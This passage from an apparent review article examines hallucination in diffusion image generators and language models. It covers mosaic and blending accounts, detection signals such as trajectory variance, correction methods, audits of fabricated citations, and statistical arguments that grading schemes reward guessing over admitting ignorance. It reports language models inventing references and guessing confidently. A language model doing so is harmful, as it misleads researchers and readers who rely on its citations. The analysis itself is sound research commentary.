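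Neither FID nor the memorisation test measures how many images are fabrications. Some CIFAR-10 images from the smoothed models combined a frog with a car or a cat with a dog. Zhou and colleagues present these as creative generalisation, but a frog-car hybrid is a fabrication if the true distribution consists of photographs of real animals and vehicles. They also present a grey, short-eared cat with a caracal's face as a clear example of generalisation, without asking whether such an animal could exist.

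When the researchers generated images directly from the smoothed formula, without a network, very high temperatures stopped any training image from ever dominating, so the sample kept changing. They warn that many of these images may be meaningless. This gives good reason to expect a trade-off between memorisation and fabrication, but the experiments measured only one side of it. Both sides could be measured with the Simple Shapes dataset, because its rule is known. Researchers could raise the temperature gradually and count copies, pictures with repeated shapes and valid new pictures.

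### Patches instead of averages

Kamb and Ganguli explain new images differently, and in their explanation the finished picture needn't contain any averages. They study convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. The score at a pixel therefore depends only on nearby pixels, and the network calculates it the same way at every position. They derived the best score a network can compute under these two restrictions.

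Each pixel now has its own guessing game. The formula compares the patch around a pixel with every patch of the same size in the training images, and moves the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the best matches. Distant pixels can therefore move towards different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, each pixel takes exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. The resulting image is a mosaic of pieces from the training images that fit together locally.

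Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The finished picture can be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Black and white stripes two pixels wide qualify, but stripes one pixel wide don't. Like the sentence about the chemist who won a rowing title, the striped picture takes every part from a source, and only the combination is new. A weighted average of the training images would be a uniform grey.

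To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the finished images. They fitted only the patch size at each noise level, which they took from the trained networks. The agreement was close on four datasets of small images, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

Networks trained on small pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same kinds of fault from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli trace these faults to the last part of denoising, when the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Part of the picture then becomes a leg or a sleeve without any information about how many there already are. This is stronger evidence than the smoothing account has for any set of pictures, because the formula predicted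 individual outputs, including the faulty ones.

The theory is less complete for networks with *attention*, a component that lets every part of an image influence every other part. On 100 CIFAR-10 images from such a network, the median r² fell to 0.77, still higher than the exact score's 0.48. In many cases, the network appeared to have formed a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the theory, but how attention changes the mosaic remains unexplained.

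### Correct letters, meaningless words

A network with access to the whole image doesn't necessarily use it. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw correct symbols but assemble them into nonsense. They measured how strongly the network's output in one region responds to changes in each part of its input. The *local dependency ratio* is the share of the total squared response that comes from the same region of the input. A ratio of 1 means that the rest of the image has no influence.

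In one experiment, each training picture showed a row of parentheses with an even number of left ones and an even number of right ones. A random row satisfies this rule half the time. The network soon drew clear parentheses, but its rows of 16 followed the rule no more often than chance, even at the end of training. With rows of eight, it eventually reproduced many training pictures, but a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

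Another experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two and the bottom two had the same sum. There are 670 such combinations, and Lu and colleagues kept 200 of them out of training. A U-Net, a common convolutional design, satisfied the rule in 20.6% of its pictures, compared with about 7% for random digits (670 of 10,000 possible combinations). A diffusion transformer, a design built on attention, reached about 90%, but it had mostly memorised combinations from the training set. For both networks, fewer than 0.5% of the pictures showed a valid combination from outside that set. The transformer's local dependency ratio fell as its accuracy rose, whereas the U-Net's stayed above 0.75 throughout.

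Lu and colleagues attribute such errors to how training works. Suppose that three symbols can each be +1 or −1 and their product must be +1. Four combinations are allowed: (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +). Any two symbols show all four possible pairs equally often, so the network can detect the rule only by considering all three together. For data like these, they prove that a small network that starts with tiny weights first learns to handle each symbol almost separately. In that state, the part of the training signal that would connect the symbols nearly vanishes, and the network can stay there for a long time. If it draws each symbol independently, half of its outputs break the rule.

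The proof requires every pair of symbols to be statistically independent. Lu and colleagues say this holds in their experiments, but it isn't true of the digits. The top row is 0, 0 in only one of the 670 combinations, but 4, 5 in ten of them. The bias therefore seems to extend beyond the case they proved, so their proof doesn't fully explain it.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 common English words and 1,000 common Chinese characters. The networks first produced fuzzy shapes, then well-formed parts in meaningless combinations, and finally copies of the training data. Two large public generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, also had high local dependency ratios when they drew text, although the researchers could only approximate the ratio for models of that size.

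Kamb and Ganguli's results partly support the idea that networks learn to work locally even when their design doesn't force them to. Their U-Net could have used the whole image at every step, but late in denoising it relied on patches only a few pixels wide.

### Which account fits which error

Score smoothing is clearly the better explanation for the bell curves. A single number has no regions, so missing coordination between regions can't produce a sample at 1.5. Smoothing also fits the blurred average faces.

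Garbled text fits local generation bias much better. Averaging two words should produce smudged or half-formed letters, but the letters are correct and only their order is wrong. (An average in some internal representation might still decode into sharp letters, but nobody has shown this for garbled text.)

The picture with two squares also looks more like a failure of coordination, since both squares are sharp and in permitted positions. But the coordination can't be missing altogether. If the model filled separate parts of each column independently, with the right average number of shapes, roughly a fifth of the pictures would contain a repeat, though this estimate depends on the size of the shapes. Aithal and colleagues found about 5%. The model had learned most of the rule, perhaps because the rule here can be seen in pairs of positions, where a square at the top means that there is none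 at the bottom.

The three-legged trousers are the closest tested case to extra fingers, and they favour the patch account. That account also explains hands with seven or eight fingers more easily, because a process that doesn't count fingers can add any number of extra ones. Kamb and Ganguli predicted individual clothing images from the training photographs, but nobody has done the same for faulty hands. One could search for the training patches that best match each part of a six-fingered hand. Close matches from several different photographs would suggest a mosaic, while fingers unlike any in the training set would mean that interpolation remains possible.

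The two mechanisms can also operate together, since a network could smooth the score within each patch and also fail to coordinate the patches. Chen notes that the complex networks used in practice may behave in ways the smoothing theory doesn't cover.

### What a user would have to know

A user has to decide which distribution an image should come from before calling a blend an error. A frog car is impossible as a photograph of a real animal but unremarkable as an illustration for a children's book. Photographs of six-fingered hands are harder to judge because some people are born with six fingers. The density of such images is low but not zero, so whether a single picture counts as an error depends on the threshold ε. It may be more useful to look at how often a model produces them. A model that adds a sixth finger to one hand in ten misrepresents human hands, even if each picture could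 be real.

The user also has to know whether the feature that differs between the sources can take values in between, as skin tone can but the number of fingers can't. The user can't tell from the 1,200 training photographs whether a cat can have a caracal's face and short ears, and would need to ask a zoologist.

Every part of a mosaic image may be realistic, so to recognize an error the user needs to know a rule that connects the parts, such as the number of legs on a pair of trousers or the spelling of a word. Most people know these rules for hands, clothes and their own language, so they notice the errors. A reader who knows no Chinese would probably see nothing wrong with the invented characters that Lu and colleagues' model produced.

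## Can an image generator's internal signals reveal such errors?

Someone who can't see what is wrong with a picture could still be warned if the generator's own calculations looked different when it made an error. The best-known candidate for such a warning is trajectory variance. Aithal and colleagues calculate it from the network's guesses at the finished image, x̂₀, between two denoising steps, T₁ and T₂:

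Hal(x) = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) · Σ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − m)²

The sum runs over the steps i from T₁ to T₂, x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the guess at step i, and m is the average of those guesses. A low value means the guess changed little over those steps.

As the coin-toss example showed, no internal signal can prove that an image is an error. High variance is at best a common symptom of errors.

### Why the guess keeps changing between modes

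Chen's two training points, −1 and +1, show where the instability comes from. With the exact score and a noise level of t = 0.04, moving a sample from 1 to 0.9 leaves the guess at 1, but moving it from 0 to 0.1 changes the guess from 0 to 0.99. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, so the guess for a sample between the modes keeps changing.

Aithal and colleagues similarly attribute the high variance to a very steep score between modes. This is in tension with their account of the errors, in which the learned score isn't steep enough. With Chen's smoothed score (κ = 1), moving from 0 to 0.1 changes the guess only from 0 to 0.125. The signal is much weaker but still present, because the guess near a training point still doesn't change at all.

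Trajectory variance could vanish with a sampler that adds no noise, such as DDIM. On Chen's ramp, the guess at any moment is x/(1 − δ), which is also where the sample ends. The guess therefore never changes, even though the sample ends between the training points. (This follows from Chen's formulas but doesn't appear in either paper.) Real networks don't learn an exact ramp, but the example is a reason to expect trajectory variance to work better with DDPM than with DDIM.

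### The original results

Aithal and colleagues tested the measure on their bell curves, the Simple Shapes pictures and the generated hands. They discarded samples with high variance and counted how many they had removed.

| Data | Errors removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of bell curves | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands (about 130 labelled images) | 80% | 81% |

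They chose the steps separately for each dataset. On the line they used the last 15 steps. For Simple Shapes they used steps 850 to 700 of 1,000, because the pictures had usually settled by step 700. They acknowledge that detection depends on choosing the right steps. A user with a new model and no labelled errors wouldn't know which steps to choose.

Aithal and colleagues call the result on hands proof that mode interpolation is related to errors in real photographs. This claim is too strong, because a network that assembles a hand from local patches could also keep changing its prediction of the fingers. Unstable predictions therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations.

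### How many valid images does a filter discard?

Suppose a model generates 10,000 images and 5% of them are errors, roughly the rate for Simple Shapes. A filter that removes 95% of the errors and 5% of the valid images discards 475 of the 500 errors and 475 of the 9,500 valid images, so half of the discarded images are valid. The remaining 9,050 images contain 25 errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

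The filter's usefulness depends on the task. Someone who needs 9,000 clean pictures loses little by discarding the flagged ones, because the model can easily make more. But any particular flagged picture has only a one-in-two chance of being an error.

The chance gets worse as errors get rarer. If one sample in 400 is an error, a filter with the 95% and 98% from the first row of the table discards about eight valid samples for every error. The hands have the opposite problem. Among the 40 faulty and 88 correct hands, the filter would discard 32 faulty and about 17 correct ones, which leaves 8 errors among 79 images, or about 10%. (All these figures are arithmetic from the reported percentages.)

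### Later tests of trajectory variance

*When to Lock Attention* has since adopted the measure for video, but two other groups tested it against labelled errors, with much weaker results.

Triaridis and colleagues searched for the best settings, then discarded the 10% of images with the highest variance. This removed 17.6% of the errors on a dataset with the Simple Shapes rule and 9.2% on hands. Discarding 10% at random would remove about 10% of the errors, so the filter did no better than chance on hands. It worked far better on a grid of bell curves, where discarding 5% of the samples removed between 34.5% and 71.3% of the errors, depending on how long the model trained.

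The study used DDPM for the grid and DDIM for the pictures, which matches the pattern that Chen's formulas suggest. Pictures differ from bell curves in many other ways, though, and the study didn't compare the two samplers on the same data.

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues ran the other test in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, comparing trajectory variance with two signals of their own, explained below. They report ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen valid image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

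| Signal | Animal faces | Human faces | Handwritten digits | Simple Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory variance | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Local manifold instability | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A filter that removes 95% of errors and keeps 95% of valid images must have an AUC of at least 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95), so 0.58 on Simple Shapes is far below the original result. The two groups defined errors slightly differently. Sobieski and colleagues counted a picture as an error if it had a shape in the wrong column or more than three shapes. A picture with only two squares, the typical error in the original experiment, might have counted as valid.

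But they found trajectory variance highly effective on hands. Their sampler added no noise, so the choice of sampler can't fully explain why the signal works in one study and fails in another.

The most useful steps also varied. Sobieski and colleagues got their best result on Simple Shapes from roughly steps 220 to 60, far from the 850 to 700 of the original experiment. The best range was near the end of denoising for human faces and near the beginning for animal faces. When the AUC is as low as 0.55, a range may come out best only by chance in that sample.

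### Signals from the surroundings of an image

*Local manifold instability* measures how sensitive a generated image is to its starting noise. The program generates the image 32 more times, changing the original noise slightly each time. If the resulting images differ a lot, the original was unstable. These extra generations make the method too slow for routine use.

*Local intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent ways an image can change and remain plausible under the model. An image of a plain disc that can move only horizontally or vertically has a dimension of two, however many pixels the disc contains. To estimate the dimension, the program adds a little noise to the finished image and uses the network to predict that noise. The network can detect noise that makes the image implausible, but not noise that turns it into another plausible image. Each independent direction of plausible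 change therefore adds about one unit to the total squared error, so the total approximates the dimension.

Sobieski and colleagues expect errors to have a higher dimension because the model treats impossible changes, such as adding a finger, as plausible. This signal worked better than the other two on hands, but it was weaker elsewhere, as the table shows. A complicated but correct image can also have a high dimension.

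### Sharpening the score during generation

A signal that marks trouble during denoising could also help to correct the image before it is finished. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu tried this in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (November 2025). In one dimension, they replace the learned score s with

s − α · s″

where s″ is the second derivative of the score and α sets the strength. Between two modes, the score changes from a pull to the left into a pull to the right, so its graph has a trough followed by a peak. The second derivative is positive in the trough and negative at the peak. Subtracting it deepens the trough and raises the peak, which strengthens both pulls. Near a mode the graph is almost straight, s″ is close to zero, and the correction does very little.

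An image has thousands of dimensions, and the *Laplacian* adds up the second derivatives along all of them. Chandran and colleagues estimate it by running the network once with a small random pattern added to the whole image and once with the same pattern subtracted, then comparing the outputs. They average over three patterns, which takes six extra runs of the network at each corrected step.

The correction worked well on bell curves. Out of 100,000 samples, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28 on a line and from 1,627 to 365 on a grid. The results for 1,000 Simple Shapes pictures were less encouraging:

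| Type of picture | Without sharpening | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shape | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Unknown shape | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Blank | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Valid | 92.1% | 92.0% |

The method produced 39 fewer pictures with a repeated shape and 40 more blank ones, so it removed errors without producing more valid pictures. That may still be useful, since a program can recognise a blank picture much more easily than a subtle error. Chandran and colleagues describe the method as destructive and sensitive to its settings.

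They also plotted the Laplacian over the course of denoising. It peaked for most of the pictures that ended with an error, but also for some that ended without one, in which an extra shape had appeared partway through and then disappeared. A peak can therefore show that something went wrong during denoising, but not whether the model later corrected it. Trajectory variance could give the same false positives, because a late correction also changes the guess.

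### Other ways to steer the sampler

*Dynamic Guidance*, the method of Triaridis and colleagues, adds a classifier trained on noisy images. At each step, the classifier picks the class that the unfinished image most resembles, and the sampler pushes the image towards that class. For hands, the classes were left and right hands seen from the front or the back, so an image halfway between a left and a right hand, with two thumbs, would have to become one or the other. The researchers reported 73% fewer errors with the Simple Shapes rule and 45% fewer on hands.

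In *RODS*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) look for places where small changes to the unfinished image sharply change the strength of the score. The sampler takes a more cautious step at those places. This signal caught 7 of 8 faulty animal faces, 29 of 40 faulty human faces and 165 of 169 faulty hands. The figure for hands is less impressive than it looks, because Tian and colleagues set a very low threshold there and accepted more false alarms.

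Another method, Adaptive Attention Modulation, adjusts how strongly the parts of an image influence one another. It relies on a separate anomaly detector, which needs the original training images.

Sobieski and colleagues compared these methods with their own, *Intrinsic Quenching*, which steers an image towards a lower intrinsic dimension. The table gives the percentage of images with errors, as judged by two annotators who didn't know which method produced each image.

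| Method | Hands | Human faces | Animal faces | Simple Shapes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.3 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 25.8 | 37.3 |
| Dynamic Guidance | 29.7 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 23.6 |
| Attention modulation | 29.3 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 55.5 | 34.8 |
| RODS (curvature version) | 25.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 30.5 | 41.8 |
| Intrinsic Quenching | 9.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Dynamic Guidance had no effect on hands in this comparison, although its developers had reported a 45% reduction on the same photo collection. The two studies used different models, classifiers and samplers, and Sobieski and colleagues had to reimplement the competing methods. Their method won a comparison they designed themselves, so its large gains on hands, shapes and digits need an independent test. Its improvement on animal faces was within the margin of error.

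### Tests on large text-to-image models

The models discussed so far learned from a single kind of picture. A general text-to-image model can draw almost anything, which makes it harder to interpret an unusual signal.

Triaridis and colleagues adapted Dynamic Guidance to Stable Diffusion 2.1. A language model first rewrote a vague prompt, such as "a horse in a field", into several specific ones, with the horse galloping or lying down. During denoising, a second model switched to the prompt that best fitted the provisional picture. The share of images that 18 study participants marked as containing an error fell from 52.7% to 45.3%. Under the study's instructions, missing objects also counted as errors, so the figures cover more than bad anatomy.

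Sobieski and colleagues tested Intrinsic Quenching on Stable Diffusion XL, using 64 images from a prompt chosen because it produced bad hands. The error rate fell from 77.1% to 53.1%, compared with 67.5% for the better version of RODS. They found no single setting that worked for every picture. A high dimension could come from an extra finger on a plain background or from a correct hand in front of an intricate pattern.

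Both studies measured how much steering reduced errors, not how reliably the underlying signal would flag a single bad picture. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts errors partway through generation, using a separate network that takes in the provisional image and the model's attention to each word of the prompt. But it checks only for objects that the prompt mentions and the picture lacks, so it would miss a six-fingered hand.

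### Filtering the training data of the next model

A filter that wrongly discards valid images does less harm when the images are training data, because the model can generate replacements. Aithal and colleagues tested this by training a series of models, each only on the previous model's output.

Without variance filtering, errors accumulated. On the grid of bell curves, the 25 modes had almost merged into one by the 20th generation. On Simple Shapes, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew exponentially from the initial 5%. The researchers then had each model generate more samples than they needed and discarded the surplus, choosing either the samples with the highest trajectory variance or, for comparison, random ones. Variance filtering left fewer errors than random filtering in every generation on both datasets.

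They also produced 65,000 handwritten digits in each generation and kept 60,000. They measured the quality of these images with a version of FID based on a digit classifier, since no simple rule separates valid digits from errors. Quality declined more slowly with variance filtering.

These results are good evidence that the signal can be useful even when it is unreliable for single images. But the test was harsher than ordinary practice because it added no real data after the first generation. Aithal and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping real data in the training set prevented this kind of collapse, so it isn't clear how much filtering would help a developer who already keeps real data.

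### Checking a finished image

Most of these methods are useless to someone who has only a picture from an unknown model. Laplacian sharpening, RODS, Dynamic Guidance, attention modulation and Intrinsic Quenching all intervene during sampling. Local manifold instability needs the starting noise and the model. Trajectory variance normally needs the guesses from the original run, but there is a substitute, which Aithal and colleagues used for the digits. They added noise to the finished image and let the network guess the clean image again at several noise levels. Intrinsic dimension also works on a finished image, but both checks still need the network that made it. (A similar open model might serve as a stand-in, but none of these studies tested that.)

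An older approach uses only the finished image. In *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. They mixed the codes of two images, for example 30% of one and 70% of the other, and decoded the mixture into a picture. They trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the mixing proportion from that picture alone. At the same time, they trained the autoencoder to produce mixtures for which the critic would output zero, the value for an unmixed image.

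The critic was a training aid for producing smoother blends. Using one to detect fabrications would be difficult because it learns from pictures whose mixing proportions the researchers set, and nobody knows the proportions behind a six-fingered hand, or whether it is a mixture at all. A critic that recognised blends would also flag valid ones, such as a skin tone between two others.

Counting avoids that problem because it tests the rule directly. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, built three datasets in which every training picture follows a rule about numbers. One contains simple shapes, another contains mugs, apples and clocks on a table, and the third contains 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands. For the shapes, they trained a counting network on more than 400,000 pictures with up to three copies of each shape, so that it would also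 recognise pictures that break the rule. It counted correctly in over 99.9% of generated images. For the hands, another network first set aside pictures too deformed to count.

Fu and colleagues found that increasing sampling steps from 25 to 100 reduced counting errors in the simpler datasets but often not for hands. The error rate was only weakly related to FID, so a developer who selects models by FID could easily miss these errors.

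A counting network can check a picture from any source if the picture resembles its training images, but it can't find an error that its rule doesn't cover. Someone would have to think of another rule to catch a hand with five fingers and two thumbs on the wrong sides.

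## Do language models blend sources they remember from training?

A language model can also write a sentence like the one about Anna Berg from memory, with no passages in its input. It may have joined facts from two training texts, altered a fact from one text, or strung together likely words that come from no particular text. The sentence could look the same in all three cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

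Some models can average two sentences. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2016) describes autoencoders that compressed each sentence into a code, then decoded points between the codes of two sentences. With an ordinary autoencoder, one sentence on the path from buying groceries to horses was "horses are to buy any groceries". A variational autoencoder produced fluent sentences instead, some of them unrelated to either original. Between "he was silent for a long moment" and "it was my turn", it produced "it was dark and cold", from which nobody could guess the two sources. These experiments are mainly of historical interest, because current chatbots write one token at a time and don't compress a whole sentence into a single code.

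### False references as a test case

References to scientific papers are the clearest evidence available, because anyone can look up the title, authors, journal and identifier separately.

In a few cases, the source behind a fabricated reference is known. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a dental paper that cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its identifier didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said a language model had suggested the reference, so the model had apparently altered one real source.

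Naddaf and Quill also analyze a reference that a model generated in an experiment, which cites a nonexistent review of single-session mental health treatments. The named authors have published together, some of their real titles share words with the false one, and the volume number is plausible for the year. No two papers stand out as the sources, since the fragments could come from dozens of publications.

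The most useful collection of false references is in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. GPTZero sells software that checks references, and NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. The company scanned 4,841 accepted papers, had people verify what the software flagged, and published 100 false references from 53 papers. For each one, it noted any real papers that the reference matched or resembled.

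The table sorts the 100 references by those notes. (GPTZero didn't publish this count, and some borderline cases could go in a neighbouring row.)

| What GPTZero's note reports | References |
|---|---|
| Title from one real paper, authors from another | 3 |
| Some real content, plus the identifier or journal pages of another paper | 7 |
| One real paper, altered | 15 |
| A loose resemblance to one real paper | 14 |
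| Real authors, but no particular paper | 4 |
| Only the identifier or journal pages of an unrelated paper | 11 |
| Nothing real | 46 |

So at most ten of the 100 mix parts of several real papers, and only three do so strikingly. One of the three credits DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, and takes its date and publisher from a paper they did write. Another takes its title from one paper, most of its authors from a second and its identifier from a third.

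The seven references in the next row are weaker evidence of blending. The preprint server arXiv numbers its papers consecutively within each month, so an invented number will often match a real paper by chance.

Even the DeepFM reference doesn't prove that a language model blended two sources it remembered, because an author who copied an old bibliography entry and changed only the title would produce the same reference. GPTZero considers such errors rare in human writing, but it didn't observe how the references were written.

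The 46 references in the last row may also have sources that nobody recognised. GPTZero reported no author or title match for a paper called "Mineclip", attributed to Mehdi Azabou and others. The researchers who had cited it then said they had meant *Mine Your Own View*, a real paper by Azabou and different colleagues. The false reference kept the real paper's first author and the first word of its title.

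### Altered, mixed or invented?

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the same 100 references into five categories:

- 66 total fabrications
- 27 with a mixture of real and false details
- 4 with a working identifier that belongs to another paper
- 2 with unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname"
- 1 with an invented but plausible title

Ansari assigned the labels alone, from GPTZero's notes, and concluded that language models invent references by default and don't retrieve and corrupt real ones.

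These categories can't show how common blending is. The 27 mixtures include both real papers with altered details and combinations of several papers. A total fabrication should have no overlap with any real work, yet Ansari gives that label to "Mineclip", whose identifier belongs to a real paper. This loose labeling probably explains much of the gap between Ansari's 66 and the 46 in the table above.

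Ansari also suggests that one false reference in a NeurIPS paper came from contaminated training data, because the same reference had already appeared in a 2024 preprint. But both papers are called "NFL-BA" and concern near-field light bundle adjustment, so the preprint looks like an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper. The authors may have reused their own bibliography.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models mostly distort real references. Ten commercial models wrote 69,557 references in four fields. A program searched three databases for the closest real paper and scored the match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. References below 80 counted as hallucinated, and Naser divided them by score:

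| Score | Naser's label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

Most of the "hallucinated" references were therefore probably genuine. Naser used another model to check 75 of the "probable real" ones on the web, and it classified 71 as genuine. Excluding the "probable real" group, about 74% of the remaining references are near misses and 14% are fabrications (calculated from the table).

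But a near miss can also be a mixture of papers or an invention, because the score only measures the closest single match. The DeepFM reference, which mixes two papers, would count as a near miss because it would get 60 points for its title and nothing for its authors or year. A reference with an invented title can get the same score. "Deep learning for bridge inspection" shares four of six different words with "Deep learning for bridge monitoring", which gives 40 points, and a matching year adds 20.

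The two samples also differ. Naser studied references straight from the models, whereas GPTZero studied references that remained in accepted papers. GPTZero also left out errors that a person might plausibly make, which would remove many mild distortions. The type of error varies between models too. Distant chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's unconfirmed references and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, but only 1–3% for nearly all the other models.

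*CiteAudit* (2026) distinguishes between a paraphrased title and a realistic title that isn't based on any real work. This distinction is right, but readers often can't tell from the title alone which kind it is.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 computer science references from memory and checked each part of a reference separately. Every model got author names wrong more often than any other part. When the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had to give 15 references at once, it got 40.2% of the titles right but only 13.1% of the author lists, so at least 27% of its references had a correct title and wrong authors. The titles were real, but the study doesn't report whether the wrong names came from another real paper.

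Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the model's activations. A classifier trained on one field, such as author names, performed close to chance on the others. They take this as evidence that errors arise differently in each field, but names and titles are such different kinds of text that that difference alone could stop a classifier from transferring.

### Counting false references in the literature

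Audits of published papers define false references differently, and whether they count blends depends on the definition. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts both non-existent works and real works with largely wrong author lists. By that definition, about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers contains at least two likely false references. GPTZero listed false references from about 1% of the papers it scanned, but the company says it found hundreds and published only 100.

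Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in four large collections of papers, counting only those whose titles don't exist. They used the rate of unmatched references before language models became popular as a baseline and attributed the later excess to hallucination. They estimated 146,932 false references for 2025. This method would miss the DeepFM reference because its title is real.

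The problem extends beyond NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies nearly 300 affected papers at conferences on language processing. But automated searches raise many false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on computing education, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines 939 supposedly phantom references in AI survey papers and attributes 78.5% of them to errors in reading the text.

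### When a common fact displaces a rare one

*Knowledge overshadowing* is the most specific explanation of how a model might join two remembered facts. Suppose a country's president appears by name a thousand times in the training data and its best-known harpist appears once. A question about the harpist shares most of its words with the sentences about the president, so the model may answer with the president's name. That answer combines the subject of the rare fact, the harpist, with the content of the common one, the president's name.

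Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that such errors became more frequent as the imbalance grew and as the description of the common condition got longer. They attribute this to over-generalisation, in which the model treats the common pattern as a rule that also covers the rare case.

Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), measures the effect with artificial training statements, which let the researchers control how often each fact appeared. They asked about the rare fact and counted how often the model gave the answer that belonged to the common one. The error rate R rose with the logarithm of the relative popularity P, the number of times the common fact appeared for each appearance of the rare one:

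R ≈ a + b · log P

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. As a hypothetical example, if going from 10:1 to 100:1 raises the error rate by 15 percentage points, going from 100:1 to 1,000:1 raises it by another 15. The law must break down eventually, since no error rate can exceed 100%. R also rose with the logarithm of the facts' relative length and with the logarithm of the model's size.

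This is better evidence of blending than any of the reference audits, because the experimenters knew which fact the wrong answer came from. The model also seems to have stored the displaced fact, because a 2024 decoding method from Zhang and colleagues, which weakens the dominant pattern without further training, reduced hallucinations by 11.2% to 39.4%, depending on the model and dataset.

The result for model size seems to conflict with the studies of references. In both of Naser's comparisons within a model family, the larger model made fewer errors, and Chen and colleagues found the same for two sizes of Qwen2.5. A possible explanation is that a larger model generalises common patterns more strongly but also remembers more rare facts, and the better memory may matter more for references.

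Overshadowing would also make models credit false references to famous researchers. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the names on false references to real people, who had 68.8% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable real references. But the valid references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent researchers. A general preference for familiar names would explain both patterns without any particular fact displacing another. *GhostCite* (2026) similarly describes false references as combinations of names, venues and terms that are common in a field.

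### A statistical explanation without blending

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala explain false statements without assuming anything about how a model combines its sources. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose the training data contain ten statements of five facts. Two facts appear three times each, one appears twice and two appear once. If we remove a statement whose fact appears only once, a model trained on the other nine will not have seen that fact. Two of the ten statements are like this, so we should expect about 20% of future statements from the same source to contain a fact missing from the training data. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, N₁/n, where n is the number of training statements and N₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once.

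A *calibrated* model, roughly speaking, gives groups of statements the probabilities with which they really occur. It therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen, without any means of telling the true ones from the false. An unseen birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In simplified form, the bound, which holds with high probability, is

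h ≥ N₁/n − m − ε

Here h is the share of generated statements that are false, and m measures how badly calibrated the model is. The correction ε is small when the training set is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If two million of ten million training statements are facts that appear only once, m = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, then at least 16% of the model's statements are false.

A model could avoid these errors by only repeating its training statements. Its m would then be about 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero. A diffusion model that follows the exact score avoids errors in the same way, by copying its training images.

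However, this framework uses an unusual definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it, whatever the statement means. A valid combination, such as "the chemist Anna Berg was born in Norway's capital", would count as a hallucination if no document could contain it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. They showed that training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

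They also blame the way developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Without such a penalty, guessing a title for the dissertation gives a model a higher average score than admitting it doesn't remember one.

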